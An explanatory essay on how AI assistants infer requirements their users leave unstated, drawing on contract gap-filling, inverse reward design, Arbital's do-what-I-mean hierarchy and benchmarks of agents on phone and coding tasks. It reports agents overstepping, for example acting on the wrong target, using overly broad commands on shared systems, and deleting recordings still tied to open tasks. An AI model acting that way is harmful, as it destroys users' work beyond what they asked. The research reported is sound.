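### Endorsed and strategic silence

Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons why a contract may not cover some event. The parties may have disagreed and preferred not to argue about it, they may have agreed but thought it wasn't worth writing down, or they may never have thought of it. If they disagreed, there is no shared intention to recover. In the other two cases, the rest of the contract can show what they would probably have wanted.

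Arbel and Hoffman also propose that contracts name an AI model whose predictions a court should consult when it finds a gap. Both parties could then run the draft through that model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. If they like the result and add nothing, their silence is an endorsement, much as if they had copied the prediction into the contract. But one party may dislike the prediction and keep quiet because raising the point could wreck the deal. Arbel and Hoffman doubt that such strategic silence should always count as consent.

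Strategic silence should be rare when a person writes instructions for their own files, because they have nobody to bargain with, but it can easily occur when a team writes the list. Suppose the finance department wants to keep invoices for ten years and the IT department for three, so they leave invoices out of the clean-up rules to avoid an argument. An assistant that infers seven years from common practice would settle a dispute that its users had deliberately left open.

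For a single user, endorsement is the more useful idea. If an assistant says it will keep every file that has no other copy, and the user reads this and tells it to go ahead, the user has endorsed that requirement. The user's silence is not evidence of agreement if they never saw the message.

### Inverse reward design

Designers leave out some requirements because they never pictured the situations where those requirements would matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this case. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes an objective for a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible, thinking only of places with grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava and may drive straight into it if it takes her objective literally.

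Their method treats the stated objective as evidence about what Alice wants instead of as a definition of it. It assumes that authors tend to choose objectives that would produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The robot can then work backwards from her choice:

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φₛ) / Z(w).

Here s is the stated objective and M is the set of situations Alice had in mind. A candidate for what she really wants is w, a list of weights on features such as the number of grass or lava squares the robot crosses. P(w) is the probability the robot gave that candidate before it saw her objective. φₛ is the average amount of each feature the robot would meet if it pursued s in M, so w·φₛ is how good that behaviour would be if w were what Alice wanted. A higher β means the robot assumes she is more likely to choose well. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every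 objective she could have stated, so a candidate becomes more likely only if the stated objective serves it better than the alternatives would. ∝ means "is proportional to".

There is no lava in the places Alice had in mind, so the robot would cross zero lava squares there under any objective she could have written. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the exponential and throughout Z(w), so it doesn't affect the result. The robot's beliefs about lava stay the same if they didn't initially depend on its beliefs about grass. The robot does learn about grass, because other objectives would have led it across more or less grass.

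In the earlier terms, u is 1 for lava. No author mentions lava, whether they would hate the robot to enter it or wouldn't mind, so their silence is no evidence either way.

The same calculation works for a clean-up. Suppose an author tests instructions on a folder that holds one installer and one report. The author can choose between "delete installers only" and "delete everything". Deleting the installer is worth 1. Deleting the report is worth either 1 or −1, and so is deleting a monthly template. The assistant initially considers both values equally likely in each case. The author chooses "delete installers only".

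If deleting the report is worth −1, that instruction scores 1 and the alternative scores 0. With β = 3, the author would choose that instruction 95% of the time. If deleting the report is worth 1, the instruction still scores 1 but the alternative scores 2, and the author would choose the instruction only 5% of the time. The assistant can therefore be 95% sure that the author wants to keep the report. It is only 50% sure about the template, because the test folder contained no template.

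### Acting on the uncertainty

The robot's uncertainty about what Alice meant will not keep it out of the lava if it simply maximises its average reward across the possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot cautious by having it sample objectives that Alice might have meant and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

They tested this in a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated objective literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference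 to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned on the sorted squares and no longer had a simple relation to the sensor readings.

The researchers admit that a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The robot also needs a baseline to compare its plans with. This could be staying where it is or behaving as it would have in training, which worked best in the researchers' tests. The choice of baseline acts as a closure rule, so the method still needs a default for cases the designer never considered.

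The method also requires information about which situations the author had in mind. Alice's robot has its training map, but an assistant seldom has any record of what a user was picturing when they typed a request. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes this easier by having the designer write a separate objective for each environment. The system then combines the objectives, treating each as evidence about the same underlying wish. A user could similarly write one short list for photographs and another for invoices, so the assistant would have a record of which files each list was meant for.

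*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true objectives needn't be the same as the objectives an author is able to state, because the author may care about things they have no way to write down. But the system can infer the true objective from evidence only if it considered something close to that objective from the start.

General inference can give the robot a better starting point. A robot with no assumptions about lava can only avoid it or ask. A language model trained on a great deal of text about lava could start with a strong presumption that Alice wants her robot to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to Grice's listener, with the designer as the speaker, and Grice includes background knowledge among the things a listener uses.

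### The do-what-I-mean hierarchy

A system can use more or less of this knowledge about its user. The *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas on alignment, describes six levels of such use. It concerns a very capable AI that carries out tasks for people who check its plans, and its main example is a request to cure a patient's cancer.

1. At the lowest level, the system has no understanding of human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and people have to veto it. An assistant like this might offer to delete anything, so the user would have to check every file.
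2. The next level is "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". The system knows roughly what matters to people, such as health, so its plan includes sealing the blood vessels that the surgery cuts. In a clean-up, it would propose keeping files with no other copy. People still check its plans but have fewer faults to correct.
3. At "Do What You Know I Understood", the system also has a model of what people believe, and it reports where their expectations differ from its own. If the user thinks that every file has a backup and ten files don't, the assistant points this out.
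4. "Do What I Know I Mean" requires a psychological model that predicts how users behave and what this reveals about their preferences. The system can guess that the person asking for a cure wants the patient to be healthier. An assistant might work out that the user needs space for a video project and would be happy with 19.8 GB instead of 20.
5. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the system notices when another piece of knowledge might change the user's mind. An assistant might foresee that the user would want to keep some old invoices after learning that the tax office could ask for them. Arbital recommends warning the user in such a case, unless there is very good reason to trust the prediction.
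6. The highest level is "Extrapolated Volition". The system does what the user would have asked for if they were as intelligent as the system and better at weighing arguments. An assistant might decide that such a person would want an entirely different way of storing documents, and set it up.

The intended set is closest to the fifth level, which assumes only that users know the facts. The sixth level also assumes that they have become wiser.

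Arbital warns that higher levels have their own dangers. A system that forms its own plans from a detailed model of the user has a more complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to go wrong. An accurate model of human psychology would also help a system deceive people if something else had already gone wrong. One way to reduce the first danger is to let a simpler process write the plans and use the model of the user only to flag problems in them.

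### Unusual users

General inference starts from what most people want, so it is most likely to fail someone who wants something else. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with 119 contracts, six models answered questions about hidden clauses, choosing from four options each time, and were right 87% of the time. Their accuracy was 93.6% when the clause followed the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 59.8% when it reversed that practice. (These two figures are approximate because a language model decided which clauses were usual.) All six models gave wrong answers for the same five contracts, all of which had unusual clauses. One of these clauses let a company pass its licence on to anybody without asking the licensor.

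One reply is that people with unusual wishes often know it and say so. The earlier formula holds only if users who don't want a condition never mention it, but some of them will write "don't worry about backups". If v is the share of these users who stay silent, silence multiplies the odds that a user wants the usual condition by u/v instead of u. When u is 0.8 and v is 0.4, silence doubles the odds from 9 to 18, which raises the probability from 90% to 95%.

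Arbel and Hoffman make a similar point about contracts. Lawyers tend to write down whatever isn't obvious, so the terms they leave out may be more ordinary and easier to predict than the written clauses in the experiment. But Arbel and Hoffman also note that the missing terms that lead to lawsuits may be harder to predict, because they may involve events nobody foresaw or questions the parties chose not to settle.

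The reply works only for people who realise that they are unusual. A user who copies the same old templates every month may assume that everyone does and not mention it. The assistant couldn't tell this from the request, but it might be able to from the dates on which the user last opened the files.

### The typical person's wishes

An assistant can correctly guess an unstated requirement from what most people want, without knowing what this user wants. For example, it might keep a user's old photographs only because most people would want them. The same reasoning leads to a wrong guess when the user's wishes differ from most people's. Even when the guess is correct, how the assistant made it may matter to a user who wants it to follow their own instructions.

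Arbel and Hoffman tried to separate the two sources in a smaller experiment with three contracts. The models recovered the hidden terms 88% of the time when given the rest of the contract and 68% of the time when given only its title. They estimate that about two-thirds of this success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular wording. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and they describe the models as too slow to abandon their initial expectations.

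The contract's wording made a great difference in at least one case. With an agreement between an agency and a touring musician, the leading models were right more than 90% of the time, but without it all the models together did little better than chance. Removing a more typical contract, a lawyer's fee agreement, made no real difference. The models can evidently learn about particular people when given information about them, so an assistant that can see a user's past requests and files should rely less on assumptions about the typical person.

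Another reply is that every other way of handling what the list leaves out also imposes a choice on the user. An assistant that deletes whatever the list doesn't protect follows a rule the user may never have accepted. And people often rely on a listener to assume what a typical person would want, which is why they can make short requests.

This is harder to defend for users from groups whose customs the model knows poorly. Arbel and Hoffman mention a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether the hotel had to hold a second Passover Seder. Orthodox and Reform Jews follow different practices, so the typical guest's expectations would be a poor guide to what the cantor meant. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that courts shouldn't use their method for such one-off deals unless the parties have asked for it.

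### Gaps the user cannot see

A user can check written conditions by comparing the result with the list, but the conditions an assistant infers aren't on it. If 300 files are gone and 700 remain, the user can't tell which ones the assistant kept because of an instruction and which because of a guess. Arbel and Hoffman object to a similar practice in court, where a judge privately asks a model what a contract's missing term would be, because this in effect gives the judge an expert report that neither side can question.

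Their remedy is for anyone who relies on a model's prediction to disclose the model, its version, the exact prompt and the settings, so that the other side can repeat the exercise or try a different prompt. An assistant could similarly list its assumptions before it acts, such as "I will keep files that have no other copy". The user can strike out any that are wrong, and those they read and leave in place become conditions the user has endorsed.

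A list of the assistant's assumptions may not show why it made them. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which, in most settings, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The user can still judge whether an assumption is right without knowing where it came from. The assistant's stated reason for an assumption is less useful, because it may not be the real one.

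Users could also check an answer with a second model. In the 119-contract experiment, all six models gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them, so agreement is generally good evidence that an answer is right. But both wrong answers were on unusual contracts, so a second model is least reliable for users with contracts like these, who most need a check.

Disclosure also takes up the user's time, and a list of several hundred assumptions would be no easier to check than the files themselves. The assistant could group the assumptions and put the irreversible ones first. Users may still become complacent as systems improve, a problem Arbital's page calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". If an assistant fills gaps correctly in 99% of tasks, a user who reads its assumptions every time will find nothing wrong in 99 checks out of 100, and may well stop reading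 them before an error appears.

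## How well language models guess unstated requirements

In experiments, language models have guessed unstated requirements correctly far less than 99% of the time, and their success depends heavily on the kind of requirement. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Prompts Don't Say* by giving models the same tasks with and without each requirement.

The researchers chose three tasks that a company might build a product around: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each task had 20 requirements. Some came from prompts that developers had published. A language model generated the others, either by predicting what could go wrong or by analyzing the mistakes of smaller models, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

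Each prompt included 10 of a task's 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Programs and a judge model then checked the answers against all 20. A person who reviewed a sample of the judge model's decisions agreed with 95.6% of them.

Omitting a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by about 23 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers, which the researchers count as guessing it. Of the three models tested, o3-mini guessed the most (44.7%), ahead of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. For about a third of the requirements, no model guessed the requirement with any prompt.

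The table divides the 60 requirements in three ways: by when they apply, by what they concern and by where they came from.

| Kind of requirement | Number | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to every answer | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| From published prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From imagined failures | 14 | 40.0% |
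| From smaller models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |

Models often avoided special characters or began with a summary without being told to, probably because their developers had already trained them to do so for many tasks. They were much worse at meeting unstated requirements such as warning travellers about weather that could affect their plans, which matters for only some trips and dates.

The format result is based on only five requirements, so the exact figure is unreliable. The result for conditional requirements may be too high, because an answer passed automatically whenever the condition did not apply. If only two in 100 travel requests called for visa information, a model that never mentioned visas would score 98% and count as having guessed the requirement.

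However, many of the conditional requirements came from smaller models' mistakes, so the researchers had partly selected them for being hard. Both the source of a requirement and whether it was conditional had statistically significant effects. The overall rate also depends on the task. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements.

### What developers leave out

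Developers seem to fill much of their prompts with instructions that models would follow without being told. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts. Only three of those 21 requirements were conditional, the kind that models were worst at guessing.

Developers often add a requirement only after they see an answer that violates it. Suppose a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases. One answer in ten then contains a violation, and a developer who notices every violation must read about 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the developer overlooks half of the violations, the number rises to about 59.

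A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so when someone edits another part of the prompt. Across prompts, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that of a stated one. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing its error handling. After the researchers removed conflicting requirements, accuracy varied by 0.8 points on stated requirements and still by more than 7 on unstated ones.

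Updates to the model caused similar problems. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that readers could skim. A developer who had not listed that requirement would probably not have tested for it.

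### The cost of stating everything

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, which limits how much it helps to state every requirement. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. The losses were uneven, with GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" falling by 81.3 points, although that requirement did not obviously conflict with the others.

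An average of 85% per item could mean that very few answers pass a strict checklist. If failures were independent, a model that met each of 19 items 98.7% of the time would meet the whole list 78% of the time (0.987¹⁹ ≈ 0.78). At 85% per item, it would meet the whole list less than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). For a given prompt, uneven accuracy across items would lower the pass rate further, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal.

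The true rate could be much higher if failures tended to occur together, because more answers would then have no failures. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this with lists of one to 12 constraints that a program could check, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Across 15 models, failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated (0.07 on average). Treating failures as independent is therefore a reasonable approximation, although they were more closely linked in some models than in others.

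The calculation works poorly on averages that mix strong and weak models. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models together met 41% of individual constraints and 5.7% of whole lists, but 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The strongest models presumably produced most of the answers that met every constraint. The 5% estimate for GPT-4o is also rough because it uses an average over several tasks and prompts.

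### Newer models and long lists

The models in Yang and colleagues' main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models follow longer lists, but they still fail often when a single mistake counts as failure. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's study, met the whole list less than half the time once there were seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Asking a model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct its answer or try five times helped it handle only one or two more constraints.

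Results depend a lot on how hard the requirements are. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used mostly simple rules about words an essay had to include or avoid, plus five rules on its length and structure. The table shows the share of answers that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
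| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Having more chances to fail explains only part of this decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with ten, and its failures had been independent, it would have met all 40 about 77% of the time. The longer list must also have made the model less reliable on individual rules, even though the rules Eliav added were mostly easier.

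Models seem to follow requirements better when each one applies to a particular part of the answer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents that met up to 80 constraints. When the constraints belonged to particular sections, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on average, Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. The scores fell to 0.71, 0.84 and 0.65 when the constraints applied to the whole document, although those lists were much shorter. The researchers did not check each full list for contradictions, so clashing constraints may explain some of the fall.

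These scores also give credit for partial success, so the share of documents that met every constraint was probably much lower.

Measured compliance also depends on how answers are graded. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of answers and a program passed 21.3%. It also covers AgentIF, a test that uses instructions from real agent applications, where the best model fully met fewer than 30% of them. Those instructions included conditional rules and tool descriptions, which are closer to what developers write than lists of forbidden words are.

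### Choosing which requirements to state

Since models meet some requirements by default and long lists distract them from others, Yang and colleagues tried leaving some requirements out of the prompt. A search program tested a prompt that included only some of the requirements, measured how well the answers met all of them, including the unstated ones, and used the result to choose the next combination. It tried nine prompts for each starting list of 19 requirements.

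They compared this with a second method, in which a model rewrote the prompt using the same measurements. The rewritten prompts grouped related requirements and ordered them more logically. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Task | All 19 stated | Selected requirements | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
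| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Selecting which requirements to include shortened the prompts by more than 40%, but it clearly improved accuracy only for product descriptions. The program dropped 77% of format requirements, compared with about 53% of requirements overall, which fits the finding that models often meet format requirements without being told to.

Neither method can discover an unlisted requirement, because both need a way to check each requirement. The best selection of requirements for the prompt also depends on the model, so a model update can cause failures on a requirement that the prompt no longer includes. The researchers therefore recommend testing the full set of requirements after every change, including those left out of the prompt.

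### Phone tasks with discoverable constraints

A model that writes a single answer can fill gaps in a request only from the prompt and its general knowledge, but an agent can also search its environment for information. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested how well agents do this, using 205 short requests on a simulated iPhone. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone, following a written description of what each action should do. The agent could inspect files, calendars and settings, but it could not see the grading criteria or ask the user anything.

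The scenarios fall into four categories. In *implicit reasoning*, an agent asked to silence the phone during a medical appointment might need to let calls from emergency contacts through. *Catastrophic risk* covers irreversible actions such as deletion. In *privacy and security*, an agent forwarding an email thread to a supplier should remove internal comments about prices. In *accessibility*, an agent might need to enlarge the text when setting up video calls for someone with poor eyesight.

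An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. GPT-5.2 Pro did best in the original study, passing 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria on average, which means it met some of the criteria in many of the scenarios it failed.

### Selection for difficulty

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios to be difficult, so the 48.3% does not mean that the best agent mishandles half of ordinary requests. One model drafted a scenario and another attempted it. The first model made the scenario harder after each successful attempt, until an attempt failed or the process reached its limit. Human experts then checked that an agent could discover the hidden constraints and that other people would share the expectations behind them. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one met every criterion.

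Such a filter can lower a model's score considerably. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 tasks, discard the 800 that every model passes and the 50 that every model fails, and keep the other 150. A model that passes 75 of those 150 scores 50% on the benchmark, although it passed 875 of the original 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the pass rate for real phone requests.

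The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. However, its filter used failures by GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to select scenarios, which may put those models at a disadvantage against later ones.

### Results by category and version

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter have since added newer models to their online results. The table shows pass rates at each model's standard reasoning setting.

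| Model | All | Implicit reasoning | Catastrophic risk | Privacy | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48.3% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.4% | 35.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
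| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 25.7% | 28.6% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53.2%, the highest score so far. The list goes up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 and does not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 passed fewer than half as many scenarios as GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about ten points below Claude Opus 4.6. The overall scores have margins of error of six or seven points, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is much too large to be. The category scores are less certain because each is based on only 33 to 70 scenarios. Extra reasoning raised some models' scores slightly and lowered others'.

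### Why the agents missed constraints

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six recordings are older than the user's 90-day limit, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the date limit and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 30.2% overall, checked the reminders and deleted just the two recordings that were no longer needed.

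Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met only some criteria and found that agents often failed to look for relevant information. For instance, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the phone. One more check would have shown that the sound was playing through an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending sound or video to another device.

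Other agents found the right feature but didn't finish setting it up, or didn't undo a temporary change. When two people wanted to share a pair of earphones, 89% of the agents combined the left and right channels so each person would hear everything. Only 11% also centred the volume balance, which was heavily skewed towards one ear.

Not every failure shows poor inference. In one scenario, a phone set to Swahili could not show live captions in that language, and the agent was supposed to choose British English captions. The researchers acknowledge that this scenario may test knowledge of the iPhone more than understanding of the user. They also say their scenarios reflect their own expectations, which people of other ages and cultures may not share.

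### Coding agents with vague instructions

Sometimes an agent cannot find out what the user meant. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with 69 tasks from the day-to-day running of software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They based the tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. Each task had one correct action, and the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction by varying three things:

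- how clearly it described the action, at four levels;
- how precisely it identified the target, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates;
- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system.

The researchers ran 2,208 prompts on five combinations of model and agent software, without a human approving individual actions. A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success only if the agent had taken the intended action, touched no other target and used no broader command than necessary.

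The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives the second range without this qualification. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and each row averages over the other two variables. A run can count as both "wrong target" and "too broad".

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
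|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action at its clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Mistake would stay contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Mistake would spread | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The low success rate in the second row is unsurprising, because even an excellent agent would often guess wrong when several targets fit the instruction. It is more worrying that the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the instruction was vaguest about the target, compared with 70.9% when it named the target exactly. A vague description of the action did less harm, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

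How far a mistake could spread made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread. An agent that weighed the harm from errors would have acted much less often in the second case.

Agents were also more likely to go too far when the task involved a shared system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a stored file. The rate was 59.8% for deploying software and directing traffic, and 77.2% for managing infrastructure and monitoring, though the last group had few tasks.

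Greater willingness to act led to both more successes and more errors. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs and had the highest rates of both safe success over all runs (36.8%) and overstepping (46.3%). A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

Two of the study's three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, so stronger models might do better. The researchers produced most of the vague instructions by substituting phrases into a template, and real users may be vague in different ways. The agents also lacked the earlier conversations from which a human operator would often know which server or branch a colleague meant.

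### Common expectations and particular circumstances

The three studies support relying on a model's guesses mainly where most people want the same thing. A model can often infer from general knowledge that an explanation should begin with a summary, but it cannot infer that a recording belongs to an unfinished task. General knowledge may not help at all when "the old one" could mean any of three servers. Agents can discover some of these facts by looking, but the phone tasks show that they often don't.

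The evidence that models' guesses change between versions comes from Yang and colleagues and from the phone tasks. Ji and colleagues found that the surrounding software also affects results, though they did not compare successive versions of a model. Codex-5.1-mini achieved safe success in 25.3% of runs with one agent program and 15.5% with another.

A user planning a clean-up should therefore name the folder exactly and mention the templates they copy every month, even if they leave out more common expectations. If losing a file would be serious, they should also tell the assistant to keep anything without a backup, because a model that correctly inferred this before an update may not afterwards.

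## When a system should ask instead of assuming

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. Answering takes the user's time, so a question is worth asking only if the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when

pL > c.

Suppose an assistant is about to delete a file, and there is a 5% chance that it is the only copy of something the user needs. Losing it would do the user 1,000 units of harm, and having to answer a question would do 2. The expected harm from deleting without asking is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 2, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user wants a list of the deleted files but hasn't said how to write the date in the list's file name. The assistant has a 40% chance of choosing a format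 the user dislikes, but having to rename the list would do the user only 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is 0.4, which is less than 2, so the assistant should pick a format without asking.

The assistant is less sure about the date than about the file, yet it should ask only about the file. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would make it ask about the date and not the file. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence thresholds because they need tuning for each task. They had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

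The assistant could also keep the file without asking, an option the comparison so far leaves out. If keeping an unwanted file causes a loss of 1, the expected loss from keeping it is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. This is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should keep the file without asking. If the user badly needs the space and keeping an unwanted file causes a loss of 20, the expected loss is 19, and asking is best. The assistant should therefore compare asking with the best thing it could do without asking, which is often to do nothing when the action is irreversible.

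### Corrections after acting

The idea of putting a value on information goes back to work by Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recounts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned it into a procedure for language models. In their experiments with ambiguous questions, a model proposes five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how good its next action would be with that answer. The system asks only if

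V(ask) > V(act).

V(ask) is the expected value of acting after the user answers, minus the time and effort of asking and answering. V(act) is the expected value of acting now. If the user can respond to a mistake, V(act) also includes the value of trying again after a correction, minus the time and effort the correction takes. A wrong date format is easy to correct, so the assistant can learn the user's preference by choosing one and seeing whether the user objects. It can't learn this way whether to delete the only copy of a file, because the user couldn't reverse the deletion.

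In one test, agents cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with preferences the agents weren't told, such as wanting non-dairy milk. For new users, the procedure satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. On the ambiguous questions, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty even when the answer wouldn't change the action were nearly as accurate as the procedure but asked users more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, only the procedure reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

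Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they need more information. The study used simulated users, and its procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only with a follow-up.

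### Noticing the gap

The rule is useful only if the system notices that something is missing and can estimate the stakes. A popular way to detect missing information is to have a model do the same task several times. If the results differ, the instructions probably allow several readings, so the system asks which one the user meant.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether a model's programs disagree when the task description is defective. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task, and Richter and Papadakis compared what the programs did on the benchmark's test inputs. Depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3%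 to 73.0% of the tasks. A system that asks only when its programs disagree would not have asked about those tasks.

Agreement among the programs is harmless if they follow the reading the user intended. But on 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. Some of the original descriptions also had gaps. One asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, while the benchmark's tests expected the largest integer.

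The contradictory tasks inflate the upper end of that range. When a description contains two incompatible requirements, even a careful programmer can't tell which one the author would keep. A wrong choice is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, but the model should still have hesitated, because a programmer could have noticed the contradiction and asked.

More samples help only up to a point. Even with 25 programs per task, 23.8% to 61.6% of tasks produced no disagreement. It takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that undiscovered readings make up less than 1% of a model's output, and the researchers estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks. At the same confidence level, ten matching samples show only that other readings make up less than about 26% of the output. Sampling also can't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

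The researchers also simulated the whole dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini, which asked a question whenever its programs differed. On ambiguous tasks, the answers raised its success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. It returned a wrong program without asking a question on 23.0% of these tasks. Some of its questions were unhelpful because it could ask only about differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differed in how they handled an empty list, it asked about empty lists and did not ask about the larger mistake.

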